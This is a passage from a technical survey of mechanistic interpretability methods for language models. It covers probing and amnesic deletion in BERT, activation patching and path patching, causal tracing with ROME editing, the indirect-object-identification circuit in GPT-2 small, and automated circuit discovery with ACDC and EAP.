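Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that can be decoded from BERT's final layer but isn't used there. Probes found them easily, yet deleting them slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the words to be predicted and deleted the boundaries from middle layers, predictions got somewhat worse.

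Coarse part of speech shows the opposite result. Deleting it lowered BERT's accuracy by about 32 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by about 4. When the words were hidden, deleting part of speech reduced accuracy on determiners such as "a" from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT predicted "and" before the deletion and "rotate" after it.

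The evidence on grammatical relations is much weaker than the drop in accuracy from 94% to 7% suggests. The procedure deleted 738 of 768 dimensions, and deleting the same number of random dimensions lowered accuracy almost as much. When the words were hidden, both deletions left accuracy at 4.67%. Under the group's own rule, that result is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from deletion, although six is a small sample. Deletion misses anything a linear probe can't find, and it may also remove other properties that correlate with the target. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, new probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The random control removes the same number of directions but may not change the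 vectors by the same amount, so a property that lies along directions of large variation could look more important than it is.

The number of dimensions that a property occupies also depends on how it is measured. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe restricted to rank 10 could still tag parts of speech in ELMo with 97.0% accuracy. In BERT, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 585 directions before linear probes could no longer recover fine-grained part-of-speech tags. The two studies used different models, but they also measured different things. A few directions can be enough to read a property even when many others also carry it, and neither number measures how many the model uses.

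### Descriptions from top-activating examples

To describe a neuron, researchers often collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. This is an easy way to form hypotheses, and it worked well for the curve detectors in *Zoom In*, where Olah and colleagues could check the description against synthetic curves and the incoming weights. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that such descriptions can mislead without these checks.

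"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" examined neurons in BERT's final layer using sentences from several datasets. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. With sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron seemed to respond to dated historical events. In a collection of novels, its top sentences described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who used only one of these datasets could have described the neuron confidently and missed the other patterns.

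Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both found a pattern for 80% of 25 neurons and 82% of 33 random directions in activation space, but for only 14% of 29 random sets of sentences. This test therefore gives no reason to prefer a neuron to an arbitrary direction. Each neuron also showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

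Bolukbasi and colleagues gave two main explanations. BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction will resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences at the far end differ between datasets. They found evidence that some directions track a concept beyond a single dataset, and they recommended testing every description on several datasets. The sample was small and came almost entirely from one layer of one model. But the random-direction control applies to any method of this kind, and Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that automated feature descriptions can also score well on random structure.

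### Where the demand for interventions came from

The circuits programme was not the first to call for causal tests, and its own early evidence, including most of "Zoom In", was partly descriptive. *Curve Circuits* (2021), a later study of the curve detectors, also tested its account by rebuilding the circuit by hand. If a handmade circuit responds as the original does, the description is enough to reproduce those responses, but the match alone doesn't show what the rest of the network does with them.

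Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were meanwhile intervening on language models. Giulianelli and colleagues, cited by Elazar and colleagues, changed the activations of a recurrent network in 2018. Jain and Wallace overwrote attention weights in 2019. Amnesic probing followed in 2020, as did Vig and colleagues' work on causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect passes through a chosen component. Joshi and colleagues cite Vig and colleagues as their source for activation patching, now a standard tool of circuits research.

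Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the history of these two communities through the word "mechanistic", which they find researchers use in four ways. The narrow technical sense requires a causal claim, while the broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. The narrow cultural sense refers to the community that grew up around the term, and the broad cultural sense to the whole field of interpretability. By the narrow technical definition, amnesic probing counts as mechanistic and an attention map doesn't, whichever community produced them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, reports that NLP researchers initially criticised the newer community for "rediscovering" existing methods, while that community's defenders argued that its detailed explanations gave deeper insight.

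The critics have a good case on interventions, since NLP researchers published theirs first, although that doesn't tell us how much circuits researchers borrowed. The circuits programme deserves more credit for what it tried to explain. Amnesic probing can show that BERT's last step depends on part of speech, but not which components supplied that information or how they computed it. The account of induction heads identifies the components and what each one reads and writes, and makes predictions that other researchers could test by intervening.

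### An audit of published claims

By 2021 the difference between decodable and used was well documented, but the wording of many later papers still blurs it. The pilot study by Joshi and colleagues was an audit of this wording. Its papers date from 2021 to 2026, and the group chose them to span the main methods but did not sample them formally. The audit rates each claim on Pearl's three levels, once for the evidence that the method provides and once for the wording:

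$$\text{gap} = \max(0,\ \text{level of wording} - \text{level of method})$$

Probes and attention maps provide evidence of association (level 1), while activation patching and ablation provide evidence from interventions (level 2). Claims can be ranked the same way by their wording. "Predicts" is level 1, "mediates" is level 2, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" are level 3. If a paper trains a probe and reports that the model encodes a property, its claim is two levels above its evidence.

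Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, made the main ratings. People defined the levels, reviewed the reasoning behind the worked examples and set up a check of 43 claims against the original papers. Of those claims, 84% needed no correction. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then rated all 186 claims independently.

Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 99 had a gap (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%). The gap was one level in 76 of them and two levels in 23. Gaps were about as common in the body of a paper as in its abstract, so lack of space doesn't explain them. The average gap rate was highest for papers on circuit discovery, at 64%, and lowest for applied work, at 35%.

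The exact percentage deserves little weight. Joshi and colleagues caution that "encodes" is often an informal way of saying "is decodable from", and that "the circuit" may mean only the circuit a paper found. Reclassifying the 12 claims whose gap depended only on such conventions lowers the rate to 47.0%. The ratings also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Among the seven models, the share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%, and their agreement on the level of the wording fell short of the threshold the group had set in advance. The audit is also inconsistent about its main example, because its checklist for other researchers classes "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. The ratings don't show how often researchers meant the stronger claim.

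Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition are the standard tools for measuring how many dimensions a set of activations or a matrix occupies. The rating guide places both at the level of association, along with probes and attention maps. Under the guide, a paper that used only these tools and concluded that a model computes in a few dimensions would have a gap of two levels between its evidence and its claim.

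## How ablation and activation patching work

Ablation and activation patching both overwrite part of a model's internal state while the model runs. The researcher chooses the replacement value, and this choice affects what the experiment can show.

### Three kinds of ablation

Ablation is older than the transformer. Millière and Buckner describe in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* how connectionist researchers in the 1980s disabled units at random and found that a network's performance declined gradually. Later researchers disabled chosen units to learn what each contributed, much as geneticists knock out a gene.

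In a transformer, one runs the model on a set of prompts and records some measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference. One then repeats the runs while overwriting a component's output, and compares. There are three common replacements:

- **Zero ablation** sets the output to zero. It tests whether the model needs anything the component writes, including any part that is the same on every prompt.
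- **Mean ablation** sets the output to its average over a dataset. It tests whether the model needs the output to vary with the input.
- **Resample ablation** uses the component's output on another prompt. It tests whether the model needs whatever differs between the two prompts.

If a head adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt and later layers depend on it, zero ablation might damage the model badly and make the head look important for any behaviour being measured. Mean ablation would preserve that vector and change almost nothing, because the head's output hardly depends on the prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special significance as an activation. But the mean can also be a value the model never produces, for instance when a head writes one of two opposite vectors. Resampling avoids this by inserting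 a value the model produced on some input.

Resampling also lets researchers choose what to change. Replacing activations from a run on "The Colosseum is in" with those from an unrelated sentence changes the topic, grammar and landmark together. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest narrower changes. An Italian translation changes only the language, and "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. Swapping between "in the city of" and "in the country of" changes which fact about the landmark the model has to recall.

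### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching usually takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Louvre is in", and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Louvre prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value from the clean run. Later layers compute as usual.

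Suppose the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the improvement by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2.5 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 0.75$$

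The patch recovers 75% of the logit difference, a score of 0.75. Before the patch, the model gave "Paris" about 7 times the probability of "Rome", and afterwards it gives "Rome" about 12 times the probability of "Paris". A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean logit difference. The score can be negative if the component pushes the output away from the right answer.

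Scores for different components need not add up to 100%, so a score of 75% doesn't mean the component contributes three-quarters of the effect. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so restoring either the landmark's embedding or the final vector at the last position recovers 100%. A patch can also raise the score by damaging the model's computation. If it made the two cities equally likely, the logit difference would rise from −2 to 0 and the score would be 33%, although the patch had restored nothing about the Colosseum. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the scores of the individual answers as well.

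Researchers repeat the patched run for each component and average the results over many pairs of prompts. They typically start with the whole residual stream at each layer and position, then move to heads, MLP layers and sometimes neurons. Once they have a candidate circuit, they patch many components at once to check that it accounts for the behaviour.

### Restoring a clean value and inserting a corrupted one

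The same pair of prompts allows the reverse experiment, which is to save a value from the corrupted run and insert it into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call restoring a clean value "denoising" and inserting a corrupted one "noising". Inserting is the same operation as resample ablation, and its score is the share of the logit difference that the model loses:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{patched}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

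If the effects of components added up, both experiments would give a component the same score. They give different scores when components interact, as in the imaginary circuits from earlier, where C depends on A and B. Each component has the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and C determines the answer. In an AND gate, C is 1 only if both A and B are 1, while in an OR gate, C is 1 if at least one of them is.

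| Run | A | B | C in an AND gate | C in an OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A restored | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, with corrupted A inserted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The results for B are the same. A researcher who only restores clean values would therefore identify only C in the AND gate, and one who only inserts corrupted values would identify only C in the OR gate. Transformers contain both kinds of structure. A head that needs the output of an earlier head behaves like an AND gate, and two heads that can perform the same function behave like an OR gate.

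### Path patching

Patching a component affects every later component that reads its output, so the result doesn't show which of them matters. For example, component A could affect the output C entirely through B, or it could act on C directly while B reads A and strengthens or weakens the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary patching can't distinguish these two structures. Path patching can, because it changes A's signal along only one route.

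*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence. It used the following procedure to measure the effect of a sender head on a receiver, which can be a later head's query, key or value, or the final residual stream.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, and save the activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt again, with the sender's output taken from the second prompt and all other heads frozen at their original values. The MLP layers and layer normalisation recompute.
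3. Save the value the receiver would take in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver to the saved value, and measure the logit difference.

Freezing the heads removes every route that passes through a third head. Routes through MLP layers remain, so a "direct" effect in this sense may still pass through them.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. Written out in full, with a separate label for every place where the input $x$ appears, its output is

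$$x_1 + f_0(x_2) + f_1\big(x_3 + f_0(x_4)\big)$$

Each label marks one path. To test whether the second layer uses the first layer's output, one sets $x_4$ to a different input and leaves the other three alone. A hypothesis is then a list of paths that supposedly matter, and all other paths receive the different input. The paper scores a hypothesis by how little the output changes:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change when only the unlisted paths get the other input}}{\text{average change when all paths get the other input}}$$

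Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer, attention-only model. The paths in that account (from the tokens to the query and value, and through a previous-token head to the key) explained only 28.2% of what the model's two induction heads contribute. An account scores 0% if it is as inaccurate as assuming the two heads don't matter, and 100% only if it gives the same loss as the original model on every token.

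Part of the gap arose because several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position and so write a transformed copy of the current token, which the induction heads could also have learned to read. Adding these routes raised the total to 48.6%. The score rose from 64% to 86% for the value paths and from 49% to 73% for the query paths, but only from about 53% to 56% for the key paths. This suggests the keys also use information from before the preceding token, which fits Scherlis's finding that matching on two preceding tokens explained more than matching on one. The measure is strict because errors on different tokens cannot cancel out, but the textbook mechanism is still clearly a simplification of what these heads do on ordinary text.

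### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs at least one forward pass per component for every pair of prompts. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 36,864 MLP neurons, and the number of passes multiplies if one patches each token position separately. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once by treating the metric $m$ as a linear function of each activation $a$:

$$m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}} \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

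The gradient measures how the metric responds to a very small change in the activation, and the difference in brackets is how far a patch would move the activation. Their product is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. Computing it takes one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass through the corrupted run, regardless of the number of components. To estimate the effect of inserting corrupted values instead, one takes the gradient in the clean run and reverses the difference.

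The estimate is exact only if the metric changes linearly between the two values. Softmax functions can be far from linear. For example, if a head attends to two positions and the score for one is 6 higher, that position receives 99.8% of the attention. A patch that reverses the scores would reduce this to 0.2%, but the softmax is almost flat at the starting point, so the linear estimate predicts a drop of only about 3 percentage points. The estimate can also be unreliable when a component raises the metric by one route and lowers it by another. It is then a small difference between two large numbers, and a modest error in either can change its sign.

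Heimersheim and Nanda mention attribution patching, along with a variant called AtP\*, as a way to speed up searches in large models. Checking the highest-scoring components with real patches removes false positives, but it won't recover components that the estimate wrongly placed near zero. Gradients can do well at a coarse scale, which is an easier test than finding individual heads or neurons. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Across windows of ten layers, the rank correlation between gradient-based scores and the effects of real patches was 0.90 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream.

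### Causal mediation and causal tracing

Activation patching in language models grew out of causal mediation analysis. In Pearl's example, a drug affects patients directly but also gives them headaches, for which they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats neurons and attention heads as mediators, the role aspirin plays in Pearl's example.

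Their subject was gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They measured three effects of this change:

- The total effect is the relative change in the ratio, here 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.
- The indirect effect of a component is the change when the prompt still says "nurse" but the component takes the value it would have with "man".
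- The direct effect is the change when the prompt says "man" but the component keeps its value from "nurse".

Researchers measure the indirect effect by inserting a changed value into an otherwise unchanged run. For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", whose continuation shows whom the model takes "she" to be. In GPT-2 small, changing the attention of 10 heads matched the effect of changing all 144, and most of the important heads were in the middle layers. A randomly initialised model showed no such pattern. Vig and colleagues concluded that a few components account for much of the model's gender bias. However, many of the other heads reduced the effect, so the total for all 144 is a net figure in which some contributions cancelled out.

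*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used causal tracing, which works in the opposite direction by restoring clean values. Given a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", the method adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle". It then restores one internal state at a time to its value from the run without noise, and measures how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

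Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, gave to the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. When Meng and colleagues held the MLP outputs at their corrupted values, restoring the residual stream in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, which suggests that this effect depended on the MLP layers above. They hypothesised that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

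They tested this by editing weights. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), changes the second matrix $W$ of one MLP layer:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top$$

The vector $k$ contains the neuron activations that represent the subject, $C$ describes how such vectors usually vary, and $\Lambda$ is the output direction that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the location of the Space Needle. The added matrix has rank one, so for any input it can only add a multiple of $\Lambda$ to the layer's output. Meng and colleagues found that, averaged over many facts, edits generalized best to rephrased prompts when made at the subject's last token in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. This matched the causal tracing results, which they took as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

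### Where tracing finds a fact and where editing works

Two measures can agree on average without agreeing for individual facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, answered correctly. For each fact, it compared the tracing effect at each layer with how well a ROME edit at that layer replaced the right answer with a false one.

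If tracing found the best place to edit, facts with a large tracing effect at a layer should be easier to edit there. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues then tried tasks that seemed closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or forcing the right answer from a noised prompt, but the tracing effect never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

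The result is unlikely to be only a ceiling effect. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods, a second dataset, GPT-2 XL, and measures of whether an edit carried over to rephrased prompts or spilled over to related facts.

The study refutes the assumption that tracing a fact reveals which MLP layer to edit. It also undermines the common practice of using successful edits to validate claims about where a fact is stored. An edit that works in most layers is poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited one, which weakens the argument Meng and colleagues drew from their own edits.

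The result is consistent with what causal tracing found about the forward pass. Restoring certain activations does bring back the right answer, and Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the role of the subject's last token. Tracing is used to find which activations carry a fact during a run, but editing weights in other layers can also change the answer. This is because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. Successfully restoring a layer's activations or editing its weights doesn't show that the layer is necessary.

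Recent results are mixed. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tracing scores correlated strongly with editing success across layers in LLaDA (0.98) but only weakly in Dream (0.33), where editing worked over a much wider range of layers. These correlations are across layers rather than across facts, so the LLaDA result does not conflict with the findings of Hase and colleagues. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the location found by causal tracing can also depend on the prompt's wording. Tracing placed "Paris" at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third version. These are only a few examples, and some prompts make it clearer than others that a city is expected, but they are a reason not to draw strong conclusions from a single layer number.

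### How the corruption and the metric change the result

Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing experiment on GPT-2 XL but swapped the subject for a similar one instead of adding noise. With 145 pairs of prompts, the clear peak around layer 16 almost disappeared. Across their settings, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as swapping did, though swapping gave sharper results on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

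Restoring several neighbouring MLP layers at once also contributed to the peak. With noise, this gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the summed effects of restoring the same layers one at a time, and single layers showed only a weak peak. Layers may work together in ways that single-layer patches miss, so the result applies to the group rather than to the layer at its centre. Together, these findings make the case for storage in a narrow band of MLP layers considerably weaker than the original traces suggested.

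Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts a model into states that did not occur in training. They tested prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". The heads that copy the name give "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. Swapping names in the prompt moves this attention to the other name, as it should, but noise splits it between the two (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the earlier heads that direct this attention fully recovered the logit difference after a swap (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend swapping tokens whenever a suitable replacement exists. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves nothing to restore.

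Both guides prefer the logit difference to probability as a metric. An increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probability can also hide components that lower the right answer's logit. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the corrupted run gave the right name a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The logit difference identified both heads known to lower the right name's logit, but probability identified only one. Accuracy is worse for exploration, because it ignores any contribution that doesn't change the top answer and may attribute the whole effect to the one that does. When a study concerns the model's whole output rather than a choice between two answers, both guides accept the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from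 another.

Finally, patching reveals only components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda found at most one of the three main name-copying heads when they changed the second "John", but almost every method found all three when they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes when searching for components, and a wide range of prompts when testing a finished circuit. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) treat substituting values from other inputs, substituting constants and adding noise as distinct operations that identify different components. They also recommend that anyone locating components to edit or steer a model judge those components mainly by how well the editing or steering works.

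## Finding a circuit and scoring it: from indirect object identification to automated search

To turn patching results into a circuit, researchers must link the important components into a route from the prompt to the answer and check that the route accounts for the behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* did this for a short grammatical task in GPT-2 small, and its circuit became a standard test case for new methods. The paper also proposed three criteria for judging circuits. Automated searches have since relied mostly on one of them, faithfulness, and their results depend heavily on how researchers measure it.

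### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". Researchers at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley called this task indirect object identification (IOI). A simple way to solve it is to list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

The team generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. For path patching, the team took replacement values from matching sentences with three different, unrelated names. For ablation, it used averages over such sentences. These averages preserve what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, but remove the information about which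 name to choose.

The search started at the output and worked backwards. Path patching first identified the heads that act directly on the logits at the final word, "to". It then identified the heads that determine where those heads attend, and so on back to the names. The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example | Identified by patching the route to |
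|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit | The logits |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit | The logits |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" | The name movers' queries |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition | The S-inhibition heads' values or keys |
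| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first and signal the repetition | The S-inhibition heads' values or keys |
| Previous-token | 2 | Record at the word after the first "John" that "John" came before it | The induction heads' keys |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly copy names, and take over when the name movers are ablated | The logits, after ablating the name movers |

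Path patching shows that a head matters along a given path, but not what the head does, so the team ran further tests for each role. If name movers copy whatever they attend to, their OV matrices should turn a name's vector into a higher score for that name. The team multiplied such vectors by each head's OV matrix and the unembedding. For all three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers passed the same test with the sign reversed. The team speculated that these heads make the model less confident, which limits its loss when it is wrong.

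The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the word "John", or to avoid the position where "John" first occurred. The team separated these two signals by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences, for example with the first two names swapped or with all names replaced. The results roughly fit a sum:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. The variable $t$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The position signal has a larger effect than the name signal. Reversing both lowered the logit difference to −3.16, so the logit for "John" was higher than the logit for "Mary" by almost as much as it had been lower before.

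The team also used this account of the circuit to predict errors on new sentences. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When the team put a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the opening and the final clause, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the added length alone did not cause the errors. The team admitted that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

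The circuit also leaves a large part of the model unexplained. In its main experiments, the team left the MLP layers intact while testing the 26 heads. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together reduced the logit difference to −1.1.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when the team ablates every attention head outside a circuit $C$, and let $M$ be the full model. The circuit is faithful if the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. For the 26 heads, the gap was 0.46, so the circuit alone produced 87% of the model's logit difference.

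A faithful circuit can still omit components that the model uses. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits for a task, and either one is enough. Each would be perfectly faithful without the other. *Interpretability in the Wild* therefore adds the criterion of completeness, which requires that the circuit and the model respond alike to further damage. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit, the following difference should be small:

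$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

In the example, suppose $C$ is the first circuit and we remove all of it. The model still performs the task using the second circuit, but nothing is left of $C$, so the difference is large.

Minimality is the requirement that every head $v$ in the circuit should matter in some situation. There should be a set $K$ of other heads in the circuit such that, once $K$ is gone, removing $v$ as well changes the result substantially:

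$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

For instance, ablating two of the three duplicate-token heads left a logit difference of 1.90, and also ablating the third reduced it to 0.60, a change of 37% of the model's original logit difference. Every head met the low threshold of a 1% change, though two of the backup heads barely met it.

The circuit did worse on completeness. There were too many possible sets $K$ to test, so the team tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets that a search built head by head to maximize the difference. Random sets and whole classes gave small differences. The search found sets with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and these sets mixed heads from several classes in ways the team could not interpret.

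A comparison with a simpler circuit shows why one score isn't enough. The simpler circuit keeps 13 of the heads, leaving out the negative and backup name movers and a few others. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, even though it omits heads that demonstrably affect the output. The negative name movers lower the right answer's score, so omitting them can offset the loss of helpful heads. Tests on random sets and whole classes of heads were enough to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete, but the adversarial search found similarly large differences for both circuits.

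### Searching for circuits automatically

Finding the IOI circuit took a lot of manual work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides such work into three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour with a dataset and a metric, decide how finely to divide the model, and then patch repeatedly to remove the parts that aren't needed for the behaviour. The paper's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the third. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers and whose edges carry one node's output to another's input. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges at this level of detail.

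1. Start with the full graph $G$ as the current subgraph $H$, and choose a threshold $\tau$.
2. Begin at the output and consider each edge that enters it. Overwrite the value on that edge with its value from a corrupted prompt, which gives a candidate subgraph $H_{\text{new}}$.
3. Measure how far the candidate's predictions are from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If removing the edge adds less than $\tau$, so that
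$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau,$$
remove it permanently. Otherwise, keep it.
4. Move to the next node towards the input and repeat until every node is done.

With $\tau = 0.05$, for example, ACDC would remove an edge if doing so raised the divergence from 0.10 to 0.12, but keep it if the divergence would rise to 0.30. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next two digits should be greater than 17, ACDC kept 68 edges. All of them belonged to a circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of that circuit's component types.

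Because ACDC tests edges one at a time, it can miss redundant components. If either of two heads can perform a function, ACDC removes the first one it tests, because the other still performs it, and then has to keep the second. Which head it keeps depends on the order of testing, and Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order changed their results. ACDC also missed the negative name movers when it optimised the logit difference, because removing them improves that score. With the KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

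ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it considers. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids this cost by applying the linear approximation behind attribution patching to edges, so one backward pass gives an estimate for all of them. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out this method and its integrated-gradients variant, EAP-IG. A single formula covers both, where $x_u$ is the activation that node $u$ sends, $x_v$ is the input that node $v$ receives, and $g_k$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to $x_v$ at the $k$-th of $m$ points:

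$$s(u \to v) = (x_u^{\text{clean}} - x_u^{\text{corr}}) \cdot \frac{g_1 + \dots + g_m}{m}, \qquad g_k \text{ taken at } \left(1 - \tfrac{k}{m}\right) x_v^{\text{corr}} + \tfrac{k}{m}\, x_v^{\text{clean}}$$

With $m = 1$, the formula uses only the gradient from the clean run, so it reduces to plain EAP. With larger $m$, it averages gradients at evenly spaced points between the corrupted and the clean input. This helps where the metric is flat at one end and steep in the middle. In the earlier softmax example, the true drop is more than 99 percentage points. A single gradient badly underestimates it, while averaging over five points predicts a drop of about 98. Each step requires its own gradient computation. Researchers then rank the edges by score and keep the highest-scoring ones.

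The evidence that automated searches work comes largely from comparing their results with circuits that people found by hand. Conmy and colleagues warn that these reference circuits probably include unneeded edges and omit important ones. As a control, they also searched for induction circuits in networks whose trained weights they had reset, which left no learned circuit to find. The divergence stayed much higher in these networks than in trained ones. But two rival methods still made some progress on the reset networks, especially when they replaced activations with zeros, so a search can partly fit the score without a real mechanism.

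### A common benchmark

Separate studies used different tasks, metrics and prompts, which made their methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with two tracks. Its four tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It covers four open language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and a small model trained to implement a known IOI circuit. The benchmark specifies which altered prompt is paired with each original and has a private test set.

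The first track compares methods for finding circuits. It defines faithfulness so that 0 means no better than ablating everything ($\varnothing$) and 1 means the same logit difference $m$ as the full model $N$:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

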